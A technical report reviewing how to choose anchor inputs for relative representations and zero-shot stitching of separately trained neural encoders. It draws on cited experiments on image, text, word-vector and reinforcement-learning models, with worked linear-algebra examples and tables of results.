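# Choosing anchors for relative representations and communication between neural networks

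## What anchors do and what a good set must achieve

Relative representations are a technique for connecting neural networks that were never trained together. In a network that classifies photographs, the encoder turns each photograph into a vector, here a list of a few hundred numbers. The decoder, called a classifier when it outputs a class label, then computes the answer from that vector. The space containing an encoder's vectors is its latent space. Two networks trained on the same photographs may be equally accurate, yet the classifier of one usually does little better than guessing on vectors from the other's encoder.

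Relative representations describe each input by its similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, which both networks encode. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues introduced the technique in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, a 2022 preprint published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. The anchors are all that the two networks need to have in common, so the choice of anchors matters a great deal. The difficult cases are held-out classes, which supply no anchors but appear when the system is in use, and rare inputs, which belong to kinds that make up a small share of the data. There are few direct measurements of either case.

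### Why separately trained encoders disagree

Ordinary training does not fix the axes of a latent space. If the classifier begins by multiplying the latent vector x by a weight matrix W, then rotating every vector by a matrix Q and replacing W with WQᵀ leaves the product unchanged, so the predictions and the training loss stay the same too. The orientation therefore depends on accidents such as the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

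*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) shows that retraining a network changes the coordinates of its latent space but largely preserves the geometry. The example is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, trained five times on the MNIST handwritten digits. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Fitting PCA separately to each of the five latent spaces gives nearly the same picture each time, with the same clusters of digits in the same arrangement. Fitting it to one space and applying it to the other four gives pictures that do not match.

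The argument about W works for any invertible matrix, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others, so it does not explain why two latent spaces would differ mainly by a rotation. People have observed this, but nobody has derived it from how training works. Moschella and colleagues adopt it as their core assumption, and they acknowledge that the wider claim behind it, that good networks learn similar representations, is still debated and lacks a strong theoretical justification.

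### The relative representation

Take k anchors in a fixed order, and write x and a1, ..., ak for the encoded vectors of an input and of the anchors. The relative representation of the input is

r(x) = (sim(x, a1), sim(x, a2), ..., sim(x, ak)),

where sim is some measure of similarity. The usual choice is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, a) = x·a / (‖x‖ ‖a‖).

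This is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The resulting list has k entries however many coordinates the encoder uses, so lists from different encoders have the same length.

Now suppose we create a second space by applying a rotation or reflection Q to every vector in the first and scaling the result by a factor s. The dot product becomes (sQx)·(sQa) = s²(x·a), because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The lengths in the denominator also contribute s², so the factor cancels and the cosine stays the same.

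| Space | Anchors | Input | Relative representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Space 2: rotated by 90 degrees and doubled | (0, 2) and (−2, 0) | (−1.6, 1.2) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Space 1 with its first axis stretched by two | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (1.2, 0.8) | (0.83, 0.55) |
| Space 1 shifted by (1, 1) | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (1.6, 1.8) | (0.93, 0.97) |

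In space 2, the dot product of the input with (0, 2) is 2.4, and both vectors have length 2, so their cosine similarity is 2.4/4 = 0.6. The cosine similarity with (−2, 0) is 3.2/4 = 0.8. Both of the input's coordinates differ between the two spaces, but its relative representation is the same.

The stretch increases the input's length to √2.08, about 1.44, so its similarities to the first and second anchors become 1.2/1.44 = 0.83 and 0.8/1.44 = 0.55. The input is now closer to the first anchor, though it was closer to the second before the stretch. A classifier that had learned to rely on which anchor is closer would get this input wrong.

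Shifting every vector by t adds t·x + t·a + t·t to the dot product of x and a, and as t grows, all the cosine similarities approach 1. The shift is easy to remove by subtracting the average vector in each space. Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation layers in many networks to keep the vectors roughly centred. Uneven stretching needs a different similarity measure, such as a whitened inner product, which evens out the spread of the data in every direction before comparing vectors.

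### Zero-shot stitching

Relative representations are mainly used for zero-shot stitching, which joins one network's encoder to a classifier or decoder trained on the output of another network's encoder, with no further training. We call the two encoders A and B.

1. Choose k anchors that both encoders can process, and fix their order. These are parallel anchors: the same inputs on both sides, or matched ones such as a sentence and its translation.
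2. Encode the anchors and the labelled training inputs with A, and compute the relative representation of each training input.
3. Train a classifier on those lists of k numbers.
4. Encode the anchors with B, in the same order.
5. When a new input arrives, encode it with B, compute its similarities to B's anchor vectors, and pass the k numbers to the classifier from step 3.

No weights change after step 3, but "zero-shot" refers only to the join. The classifier must still be trained on relative representations beforehand, so an existing classifier that expects A's ordinary vectors won't work here.

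### Translation maps

Anchors have another use that avoids this restriction. Each anchor gives a pair of vectors, one from each encoder. With enough pairs, one can fit a translation map, a function that maps any vector in B's latent space to a vector in A's. A's original classifier can then be applied to the translated vectors. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of fitting the map.

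The anchor vectors of the source space form the rows of a matrix S, and those of the target space form the rows of a matrix T. Least squares gives the matrix M that makes SM as close as possible to T. An affine map also adds a constant vector. The most restricted version, orthogonal Procrustes, allows only rotations and reflections. It has a closed-form solution. If the singular value decomposition of SᵀT is UΣVᵀ, the best orthogonal matrix R is UVᵀ.

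In the example above, least squares on the two anchor pairs recovers the map from space 1 to space 2 exactly and sends (0.6, 0.8) to (−1.6, 1.2). It would work equally well for the stretched space. Procrustes gives (−0.8, 0.6), which has the right direction but half the right length, because a rotation cannot change lengths. Maiorca and colleagues correct for this by standardising every coordinate to zero mean and unit variance before the fit and undoing the target's standardisation afterwards. They compute the means and variances from the anchors alone, so an unrepresentative anchor set distorts the standardisation as well as the fit.

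They tested the maps on nine image and text datasets, using about as many randomly drawn anchors as the encoder has coordinates, and averaged the scores over many pairings of encoder and classifier. On the 20 "coarse" labels of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs also sorted into 100 narrower classes, classifiers scored 0.85 with their own encoder. Stitching gave 0.81 with Procrustes, 0.78 with an affine map, 0.73 with least squares and 0.54 with relative representations. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, Procrustes scored 0.79 and relative representations 0.36. Every map beat relative representations on all nine datasets. The comparison does not show why, but one possible reason is centring, since the maps worked on standardised vectors and plain cosine uses the vectors unchanged.

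Relative representations remain useful when many encoders must work with one another's classifiers. A translation map goes from one encoder to one other, so ten encoders would need ninety maps to cover every pair in both directions. With relative representations, each encoder needs only its own encoded copy of the anchors.

Maiorca and colleagues also conclude from these experiments that the maps between the encoders are mostly orthogonal, because Procrustes did about as well as the much less constrained affine map. That comparison slightly favours Procrustes, since standardising had already evened out any stretch along single coordinates. But the result held up fairly well when they only scaled the vectors to unit length. Both maps then scored 0.79 on the coarse labels, and on DBpedia, a text dataset, Procrustes scored 0.60 and the affine map 0.66. For encoders like these, assuming that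 they differ by a rotation seems a decent approximation.

### Agreement and information

*Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) gives two formal requirements for any such common format. Paired inputs must map to the same point whichever encoder processed them, and the lowest task loss that any decoder could reach must be no higher in the common format than in the original latent space. An anchor set must therefore make the two networks' relative representations agree and keep the information that the task needs. Real anchor sets meet both requirements only approximately.

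A set of anchors can easily produce representations that agree across spaces but lose the information needed to tell inputs apart. If the only anchor in space 1 is (1, 0), the inputs (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both become the single number 0.6. Space 2 also gives 0.6 for both, so the spaces agree perfectly, but if the two inputs belong to different classes, no classifier can separate them from these representations. Repeating the anchor 300 times does not help, because each of these inputs then becomes a list of 300 entries, all of them 0.6. Moschella and colleagues describe both cases as collapsed representations. In practice, a set is more likely to come close to this, for instance when it consists of several near-duplicate photographs whose similarities to any input barely differ.

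The opposite failure occurs if both anchors are kept but listed in the wrong order in space 2. The same input is then (0.6, 0.8) in space 1 and (0.8, 0.6) in space 2. Each network's relative representation is as informative as before, but a classifier trained on one will make errors on the other. Badly matched anchor pairs, such as a sentence and a poor translation of it, cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice.

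Any choice of anchors loses some information, because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. Maiorca and colleagues argue that text encoders store more information in the length than image encoders do. The effect on their Procrustes scores was modest. Scaling vectors to unit length instead of standardising them lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.60 on DBpedia and from 0.79 to 0.77 on TREC.

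Moschella points out that the simple relation between two latent spaces holds for the vectors that the data produce but need not hold across the whole of either space, so one cannot expect the spaces to agree on inputs unlike the data. Held-out classes may have a similar problem. Even if both encoders handle the members of such a class well, no anchor from that class links the two spaces in the region where those members lie.

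### The first results on images

The original stitching experiments on images used encoders from 2020 and 2021, so they are mainly of historical interest. Moschella and colleagues reported F1, which combines precision and recall for each class. Precision is the share of inputs labelled with the class that belong to it, and recall is the share of the class's inputs that receive the label. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here on a scale of 0 to 100. They averaged F1 across classes, weighting each class by its number of test inputs.

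The table covers one pairing, a classifier trained on ViT-base with the smaller ViT-small encoder. Both are vision transformers, and ViT-base represents an image with 768 coordinates while ViT-small uses 384. ImageNet1k is a larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes.

| Task | ViT-base, ordinary vectors | ViT-base, relative | ViT-small, relative | Stitched: ViT-small encoder, ViT-base classifier |
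|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 coarse labels | 93.2 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 fine labels | 88.7 | 87.1 | 83.2 | 73.7 |
| ImageNet1k, 1,000 labels | 80.9 | 78.9 | 76.4 | 48.3 |

The columns roughly separate the two demands. Replacing ViT-base's ordinary vectors with relative ones, while keeping its own encoder, lowered its score by 1 to 2 points, so these anchor sets preserved most of what the task needed. Disagreement between the networks caused a much larger drop. Compared with ViT-small using its own relative classifier, which is the fair baseline, the stitched system scored 4.6 points lower on the coarse labels, 9.5 lower on the fine labels and 28 lower on ImageNet1k. Small disagreements seem to do more harm when there are many similar classes, though ImageNet1k differs from CIFAR-100 in more than its number of classes.

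The often-quoted 84.3 is also one of the better results, ranking third among the twelve stitched pairings tested on the coarse labels, which scored from 53.3 to 84.7. Still, relative vectors gave a large gain over ordinary ones. On vectors from a hybrid transformer with the same number of coordinates, ViT-base's classifier scored 6.2 with ordinary vectors, close to chance for 20 classes, and 81.4 with relative ones. Autoencoders showed the same pattern. Averaged over four image datasets, joining an encoder and a decoder from separate training runs gave a mean squared error of about 101 with ordinary vectors and 8 with relative ones, compared with 2.8 for relative autoencoders whose encoder and decoder were trained together.

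### Measures of agreement and accuracy

Weighted F1 suits these balanced image sets but can be misleading when classes are imbalanced. If a class makes up 1% of the test inputs, its F1 can fall from 100 to 0 while the weighted average loses only about one point. Measuring performance on rare inputs requires a score for each class, or at least an average that counts every class equally.

The other common measures compare the two networks' relative representations directly, without labels. Moschella and colleagues used three of them, averaging each over about 20,000 inputs.

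Jaccard overlap compares the ten nearest neighbours of an input's relative representation from the first network, found among that network's representations, with its ten nearest among the second network's. The score is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share five inputs score 5/15, or 0.33.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how well the first network's representation of an input retrieves the second network's representation of the same input. For each input, the second network's representations are ranked by their similarity to the first network's representation. The score is 1 if the matching representation ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and 1/10 if it ranks tenth. MRR is the average score across inputs.

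Mean cosine is the simplest of the three measures and the easiest to misread. It is the cosine similarity between an input's two relative representations, averaged over inputs.

With 300 random anchors, two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, scored 0.34 on Jaccard overlap, 0.94 on MRR and 0.86 on mean cosine. By the paper's own formula, the 0.34 is an average overlap, about the score if every word shared five of its ten neighbours, although the paper describes it as neighbourhoods matching exactly 34% of the time. ViT-base and ViT-small, compared on CIFAR-10 photographs with 500 random anchors, had a higher mean cosine, 0.97, but an MRR of only 0.27. An MRR that low means that, for most photographs, the other model's representation of some different photograph was closer than its representation of the same one.

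In the extreme case of a collapsed anchor set, every anchor is the same input, so each relative representation is one number repeated k times. Any two such representations have a cosine of exactly 1 as long as the numbers are positive, so mean cosine is perfect even between unrelated inputs. The problem shows up in MRR, because every candidate ties for first place.

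## Gathering inputs that both networks can encode

Selection methods can only choose anchors from the available pool of paired inputs. This pool is easy to build for two image encoders, because both can encode the same photograph. The photographs need no labels, so thousands of them are easy to collect. Two sets of word vectors are just as easy to pair, using the words they share.

Pairs are harder to find when the encoders take different kinds of input. An English encoder and a Spanish one need sentences with translations, and an image encoder and a text encoder need captioned images. The two inputs in such a pair also match less closely, because a caption leaves out much of what a photograph shows and a translation can be wrong.

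### Matched observations in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning agents learn by acting and collecting rewards, so there is no existing dataset to take pairs from. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) made their own pairs in *R3L*, originally titled *Zero-shot Stitching in Reinforcement Learning using Relative Representations*. Most of their agents drove a simulated car around a track seen from above. Each agent had an encoder that turned the picture into a vector and a controller that turned the vector into an action. Some agents trained with green grass and others with red or blue grass, a more distant camera, or a different task such as driving a slower car.

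They paired observations in two ways. When they knew exactly how two environments differed in appearance, they edited the pixels of one observation to produce the other. Otherwise, they replayed the same sequence of actions in both environments. If the simulator is deterministic and both runs start from the same random seed, the car reaches the same point on the same track at every step, so frame 200 of one run matches frame 200 of the other. Maiorca describes each pair as showing the same state under two variations.

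Both methods depend on a simulator or a very simple visual change. Replay also fails if the two environments have different physics, because the same actions then take the car to different places. Two agents that see the same visuals but have different tasks don't need replay, since both can encode the same frames.

The pairs were good enough for stitching. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) built pairs in the same two ways and used them to fit translation maps. Across nine combinations of grass colours, average scores were between −4 and 175 when an encoder was joined directly to another agent's controller, 776 to 810 with relative representations, and 786 to 859 with translation maps. With controllers trained on the slower car, scores on the three grass colours fell to between 268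 and 564 for relative representations but stayed between 746 and 824 for translation maps. Since the pairs came from the same procedures, they probably did not cause that drop.

In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, agents stitched together with translation maps did much worse than agents trained as a whole. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that even a slight mismatch between the latent spaces sends the lander off course and makes it crash. They could not train agents on relative representations in this game.

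These pools also cover some situations poorly. The 2025 paper assumes that a trained agent produces observations from roughly the whole latent space, but acknowledges that more exploration could help. A competent driver seldom spins off the track, so a pool recorded from its driving will contain few frames of spins, even though a wrong action matters most at those moments.

Training on relative representations adds another difficulty because the anchors' vectors change each time the encoder is updated. Ricciardi and colleagues slow this change by blending each anchor's new vector with its previous one. Their printed formula gives the new vector a weight of 0.999, which would barely slow the change, so anyone implementing it should check whether that weight belongs on the old vector instead.

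### Anchors from another domain

Sometimes the only available pairs come from a different kind of data. Moschella and colleagues tested this with Amazon reviews in English, Spanish, French and Japanese. Each language had its own encoder, a RoBERTa transformer pretrained on text in that language, which output 768 coordinates. They trained a classifier to predict whether reviews in one language were positive or negative, and stitched it to the encoder for another language.

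They compared two sources of anchors. The first was a set of English reviews that they ran through Google Translate. The second was WikiMatrix, a collection of matching sentences from Wipedia's different language editions. WikiMatrix pairs two languages at a time, so they used English as the link and kept only the sentences with a version in all four languages. This reduced millions of English–Spanish pairs to 3,338 four-way matches, from which they drew 768 at random.

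The table gives the weighted F1 score, averaged over five random seeds, for every pairing of different languages.

| Classifier | Encoder | Ordinary vectors | Translated reviews | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| English | French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| English | Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |
| Spanish | English | 33.2 | 78.7 | 76.7 |
| Spanish | French | 47.7 | 78.6 | 75.3 |
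| Spanish | Japanese | 53.1 | 67.7 | 61.8 |
| French | English | 51.0 | 83.3 | 75.6 |
| French | Spanish | 52.0 | 82.5 | 77.1 |
| French | Japanese | 50.3 | 69.4 | 62.8 |
| Japanese | English | 53.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Japanese | Spanish | 44.9 | 70.4 | 58.5 |
| Japanese | French | 66.5 | 76.5 | 63.9 |
| Average | | 49.9 | 75.2 | 69.8 |

Wikipedia sentences work as anchors for reviews. Relative representations built from them scored about 20 points higher on average than ordinary vectors, which scored at chance level. Moschella and colleagues conclude that relative representations are robust to the choice of anchors, as long as the encoders can process the anchors properly. These encoders were pretrained on general text, so encyclopedia sentences were similar to their training data.

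But translated reviews scored higher than Wikipedia anchors in ten of the twelve pairings, and by 5.5 points on average across all twelve. In the other two, the gap was no larger than the variation between seeds. With the Japanese classifier and the French encoder, Wikipedia anchors did slightly worse than even ordinary vectors. On the harder task of predicting one to five stars, translated reviews again scored higher in ten of the twelve pairings, averaging 42.5 against 39.4.

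When the encoder and the classifier shared a language, translated reviews used as anchors gave an average score of 86.7, and Wikipedia sentences gave 86.8. The Wikipedia anchors therefore kept just as much information about whether a review was positive. Their loss across languages came from weaker agreement between the encoders.

The change of domain is only one possible explanation, because the two sets differ in other ways too. Google Translate produced the review pairs, while the Wikipedia pairs came from matching existing sentences, which may correspond less closely. Moschella and colleagues also don't report how many translated reviews they used. Translating the same number of Wikipedia sentences with Google Translate would have separated the effect of domain from these other differences.

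The result is mildly encouraging for held-out classes, since the Wikipedia anchors included no reviews. However, positive and negative reviews are very broad classes, so the result is only weak evidence about a narrow class that the anchors don't include.

Collecting pairs may be unnecessary if a single encoder already covers both kinds of input. On the five-star task, XLM-R, a transformer pretrained on many languages, averaged 58.2 across the same twelve pairings with its ordinary vectors and no anchors. That is about 16 points better than the result from four separate encoders using the translated reviews.

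### Growing a small set of pairs

When only a few pairs are known, one can try to find more by computation. In *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023) expanded a seed of 15 known pairs to 300.

The method picks 285 more anchors at random in one latent space, X, and looks for their counterparts in the other, Y.

1. Scale all vectors to unit length. In Y, place the 15 known anchors and 285 random vectors as initial guesses for the rest.
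2. Compute the relative representation of every input in X from X's anchors, and of every input in Y from the current guesses.
3. Use the Sinkhorn algorithm, which finds an approximate one-to-one matching with a low total cost, to match the inputs of Y with those of X.
4. Adjust the guesses to reduce the mean squared difference between matched relative representations, keeping each guess at unit length.
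5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, recomputing Y's relative representations each time, for 125 or 250 rounds depending on the task. Then replace each guess with the nearest real input in Y.

If B is the matrix whose rows are the guessed anchors, y is the unit vector of an input in Y, and Π(y) is its current match in X, step 4 minimises

Σ ‖r(Π(y)) − By‖²

over all the inputs in Y, where By is the relative representation of y. At first only the 15 seed coordinates are meaningful, so the matching is rough. Better guesses improve the matching, and a better matching improves the guesses.

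Cannistraci and colleagues tested this on FastText and Word2Vec, using about 20,000 words found in both. They shuffled one of the sets so that the order did not reveal which words corresponded. The scores below are for retrieving a word's Word2Vec embedding from its FastText embedding.

| Anchors | Jaccard overlap | MRR | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 true pairs | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| 15 true pairs and 285 discovered | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
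| 300 true pairs | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Discovered pairs beat true ones, probably because the method chooses anchors to make the two sets of relative representations agree, and closer agreement improves the scores on these measures. The two words in a discovered pair can differ, as long as they behave similarly as anchors.

Classification gives a more independent test, and there the gain was smaller. Cannistraci and colleagues stitched English and Spanish encoders on Amazon reviews, apparently in the five-star version. With an English classifier and a Spanish encoder, F1 was 0.44 with the seed alone, 0.48 after bootstrapping and 0.51 with all 300 known pairs. In the opposite direction, the scores were 0.41, 0.46 and 0.50. Bootstrapping recovered a little over half of what the missing pairs would have added, whereas on retrieval it had beaten the full set of known pairs.

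The word test was also favourable because every word had a true counterpart. In real pools, some inputs on one side may have no match on the other, and a one-to-one matching will still pair them with something. Rare kinds of input seem especially likely to be mispaired this way. The 15 seed pairs also provide little information about kinds of input that none of them resembles.

### Matching without any pairs

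With no known pairs, the remaining clue is the shape of the data. Suppose three clusters in one space have centres a1, a2 and a3, with similarities of 0.9 between a1 and a2, 0.4 between a2 and a3, and 0.1 between a1 and a3. In the other space, the similarities are 0.9 between b2 and b3, 0.4 between b1 and b3, and 0.1 between b1 and b2. The only matching that fits pairs a1 with b2, a2 with b3 and a3 with b1. If all three similarities were equal, every matching would fit equally well.

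Ben-Ari, Talmon and Shaham (2026), in *Unpaired Canonical Correlation Analysis*, turned this idea into a working method. Ordinary canonical correlation analysis takes paired data and finds directions in each space along which the pairs are as strongly correlated as possible. Their version first has to guess the pairs. It whitens each dataset, so that the data vary equally in every direction, and runs k-means clustering separately in each space to get 20 centres. If A holds the dot products between the centres of the first space and B those of the second, it looks for the ordering π that maximises

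Σ Bᵢⱼ Aπ(i)π(j), summed over all i and j.

This is a quadratic assignment problem, which is impractical to solve exactly for all but small sets, so the method uses an approximate solver. It repeats the clustering and matching many times, collects all the matched centres, and treats them as pairs for the ordinary analysis. Only the centres need to correspond across the two spaces, so the datasets can contain entirely different inputs. In the experiments, each space used a different half of the training data.

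Ben-Ari and colleagues also checked whether k-means centres were a better choice than random points. They measured total correlation on the true pairs, which is at most 2 because they kept two directions. Three of the datasets combine different numerical descriptions of the same handwritten digits, abbreviated PC, KL and PA. SNARE contains two kinds of measurement on single cells, and Flickr and COCO contain images with captions. The fourth column shows results using k-means centres from the first space with their true counterparts in the second, and the last column shows results from the ordinary analysis on fully paired data.

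| Dataset | Random points | K-means centres | K-means centres, true matches | Fully paired data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, PC and KL | 0.84 | 1.39 | 1.66 | 1.98 |
| Digits, PC and PA | 0.78 | 1.39 | 1.68 | 1.99 |
| Digits, KL and PA | 0.48 | 1.96 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| SNARE | 1.75 | 1.76 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Flickr | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1.57 |
| COCO | 0.28 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.77 |

K-means scored higher than random sampling on five of the six datasets, though the difference on SNARE was negligible. Random sampling did better on Flickr, so the paper's statement that k-means "consistently outperforms random sampling" is too strong. Even perfect matching raised the k-means score on Flickr only to 0.97. The k-means centres themselves seem to have been poor there, because centres from a Gaussian mixture model, another clustering method, reached 1.37.

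This comparison does not show how best to choose anchors from a pool that is already paired. In this experiment, the random points in one space had no counterparts among those in the other, whereas two separate clusterings of similar data tend to find similar centres. K-means therefore had an advantage that would disappear with real pairs, because each random anchor would come with its exact counterpart.

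The experiments did not involve stitching either. The closest test trained a nearest-neighbour classifier in one space and applied it in the other. On COCO, the unpaired method and the fully paired analysis both had an accuracy of 0.23. On the PC and KL digits, the unpaired method reached only 0.29, against 0.56 for the paired analysis. So the shape of the data can replace pairs in some cases, but the loss of accuracy varies a great deal.

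Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, did test stitching without pairs. They scale all vectors to unit length, so that the data lie on a sphere, and search for a rotation or reflection R that lays one cloud of points over the other. If θᵢⱼ is the angle between point i of the first space, after applying R, and point j of the second, the search maximises the average of

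exp(−θᵢⱼ² / 2σ²)

over all pairs of points. A large σ rewards a rough overlap of the whole clouds, and a small one rewards close matches between individual points. The search starts with a large σ and gradually lowers it.

The experiment used two identical networks trained on each of three image datasets, with 1,024 samples from each dataset. The baseline was orthogonal Procrustes, which used all 1,024 samples as known pairs. The search without pairs reached 96.6% stitching accuracy on MNIST against 96.8% for Procrustes, 72.8% against 73.5% on CIFAR-10, and 31.2% against 34.5% on CIFAR-100. Latent functional maps, an earlier method that can also work without pairs, reached 28%, 20% and 1%, respectively.

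These results took 50 restarts per dataset, because many searches end in a false alignment. The authors keep the run with the highest objective score, which can be computed without labels and tends to be higher when stitching works well. They describe the method as highly unstable, and finding a decent alignment takes about an hour. For more complicated spaces, including FastText word vectors, the method often still needs some known pairs.

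In a small example with FastText, given 100 English–French word pairs, the method ranked the right translation first for "dog" and "house", which were among the pairs. For four words that were not, it ranked the right translation first for "forest", second for "horse", third for "flower" and seventh for "bird", behind the French words for fish, chicken and cat. The method found words with related meanings, but did not always rank the right one first. Latent functional maps ranked the right translation fourth for "forest" and outside the top ten for the other three words.

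### Wrong pairs

Automatic matching and translation both produce some wrong pairs. Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing correct partners with inputs from the wrong class. For two networks trained on MNIST, their method's stitching accuracy stayed nearly unchanged with up to 85% of the anchors corrupted. They report the results of other alignment methods only as curves in a plot, so the size of their method's advantage over them is hard to judge.

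The 85% is less remarkable than it sounds, because the same method reached 96.6% on MNIST with no pairs at all, so it could disregard bad ones. The test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on data where it depends on its anchors.

A rough calculation shows how wrong pairs affect orthogonal Procrustes. If there are ten equally common classes, the vectors have zero mean, and wrong partners come evenly from the other nine classes, then the average wrong partner is −1/9 of the true class's mean. When a share c of the pairs is wrong, the part of SᵀT that links the class means shrinks to 1 − c − c/9 of its full size. That leaves 44% when half the pairs are wrong and about 6% when 85% are. At 90% nothing is left, because a partner is then equally likely to come from any class. At 85% the direction of the fit is still right on average, but such a weak signal is easily lost in noise unless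 there are many anchors.

Relative representations have no comparable averaging step, because each anchor supplies its own coordinate. If a fifth of the pairs are wrong, a fifth of the coordinates are wrong for every input. The classifier can compensate only if the remaining coordinates outweigh the wrong ones.

The corruption test also used only one easy dataset, with ten well-separated classes, and two networks of the same design. The errors were blatant and, as far as the description shows, unsystematic. Real errors are often subtler and lean in one direction, as when a translator repeatedly softens strong complaints. Adding more pairs doesn't cancel out such errors. If they fall mostly on one rare kind of input, overall accuracy may hardly change even though the system fails on those inputs.

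## Deciding how many anchors to use

Most experiments have used roughly as many anchors as the encoder has coordinates. Moschella and colleagues used 300 anchors for word vectors with 300 coordinates and 500 for autoencoders with 500 coordinates. To compare ViT-small, which has 384 coordinates, with ViT-base, which has 768, they used 500 as a compromise. Linear algebra explains why the number of coordinates is a natural starting point and why it can be an awkward choice.

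### What a set of anchors can record

Suppose the encoder has d coordinates. Scale the input x and the k anchors to unit length, and write the anchors as the rows of a matrix A, with k rows and d columns. The relative representation is then simply

r = Ax.

Any input is the sum of a part in the space spanned by the anchors and a part orthogonal to all of them. The orthogonal part has zero inner product with every anchor, so two inputs that differ only in that part get the same relative representation. If a held-out class differs from the other classes mainly in that part, no classifier using relative representations can pick it out.

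The rank of A is the number of linearly independent rows, meaning rows that are not combinations of the others. It cannot exceed k or d. Fixing a direction in d dimensions takes rank d, so it takes at least d anchors. With rank d − 1, the unit length of x determines the size of the missing component but not its sign, which is why the single anchor (1, 0) could not separate (0.6, 0.8) from (0.6, −0.8). Once A has rank d, the similarity to any further anchor is a combination of the earlier similarities. It adds no new information in principle, but it can help average out small disagreements between two encoders.

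Encoded inputs often occupy far fewer than d dimensions. If they all lie in a subspace of m dimensions, m independent anchors from that subspace are enough.

### Nearly parallel anchors

Rank counts a direction as either recorded or lost, even when the anchors record it only very faintly. For example, the anchors (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) are 16 degrees apart. They are linearly independent, so the rank is 2, but they record little about the direction in which they barely differ.

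The singular values of A measure this. Each is the amount r changes when the input moves one unit along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. It limits how much inverting A can magnify an error, measured relative to the size of the vector.

The input (0.6, 0.8) has similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to this pair of anchors, and also to the perpendicular pair (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose a second encoder gives slightly different similarities, 0.55 and 0.85. Solving Ax = r for x then gives very different results for the two pairs.

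| Anchors | Singular values | Condition number | Effective rank | Recovered input | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | (0.55, 0.85) | 0.07 |
| (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) | 1.4 and 0.2 | 7 | 1.46 | (0.55, 1.15) | 0.35 |

The same disagreement causes an error five times as large with the nearly parallel anchors, because the disagreement lies along their weak direction and inversion divides it by 0.2. If the anchors were only 1 degree apart, the error would be 81 times as large.

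The fourth column gives the effective rank, which summarizes the singular values as a single number of usable directions. Effective rank has several definitions, and this report uses exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them. It equals the full rank when the singular values are equal and is much smaller when a few dominate, so a set of 768 anchors can have rank 768 but an effective rank far below that.

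A classifier trained directly on relative representations has a milder form of the same problem, even though it does not invert A. To separate two classes that differ in a weak direction, it must put large weights on small differences between similarities, and those weights also magnify disagreement between the encoders.

Uncentred vectors worsen the conditioning, because a large shared component makes all anchors point in roughly the same direction. If every pair among 768 anchors had a cosine similarity of 0.9, the condition number would be at least 83. Subtracting the mean removes the shared component.

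For anchors spread evenly over all directions, random-matrix theory gives a rough range for the singular values, from |√(k/d) − 1| to √(k/d) + 1. They run from 1 to 3 with four times as many anchors as coordinates, and from 0.5 to 1.5 with a quarter as many, so the condition number is about 3 either way. When k equals d, the smallest singular value is close to zero. This common choice gives just enough anchors to cover every direction, but it is about the worst choice for inverting A. Real encodings are less evenly spread, which adds more directions with small singular values.

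### Accuracy with a trained classifier

Moschella and colleagues ran a preliminary test of how accuracy changes with the number of anchors. With a frozen vision transformer as the encoder, accuracy on the coarse labels of CIFAR-100 improved steadily as they added anchors. They also tested Cora, a network of scientific papers that a model must sort into seven topics, but there they trained the encoder together with the relative representation. More anchors did not always help in that setup, and some models collapsed. The plot leaves out some of the collapsed models, so the results were less stable than it shows.

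They attribute the instability partly to training the encoder and partly to graph data being a less stable domain. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot separate their effects. Training is a plausible cause, since every update moves the anchors as well as the inputs, and anchors that start out well spread may not stay that way. For a frozen encoder, the result supports using as many anchors as compute allows.

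They also suggested that the number of anchors explained one of their stitching results. They noted that performance dropped most with classifiers trained on RexNet, a convolutional network with 1,280 coordinates and the only image encoder with more coordinates than there were anchors. The table gives each classifier's F1 with relative representations, first with its own encoder and then averaged over the other three.

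| Classifier trained on | Coordinates | CIFAR-100 coarse, own encoder | CIFAR-100 coarse, stitched | ImageNet1k, own encoder | ImageNet1k, stitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RexNet | 1,280 | 80.2 | 56.0 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| ViT-base | 768 | 91.9 | 80.8 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
| Hybrid transformer | 768 | 90.8 | 83.0 | 81.9 | 59.0 |
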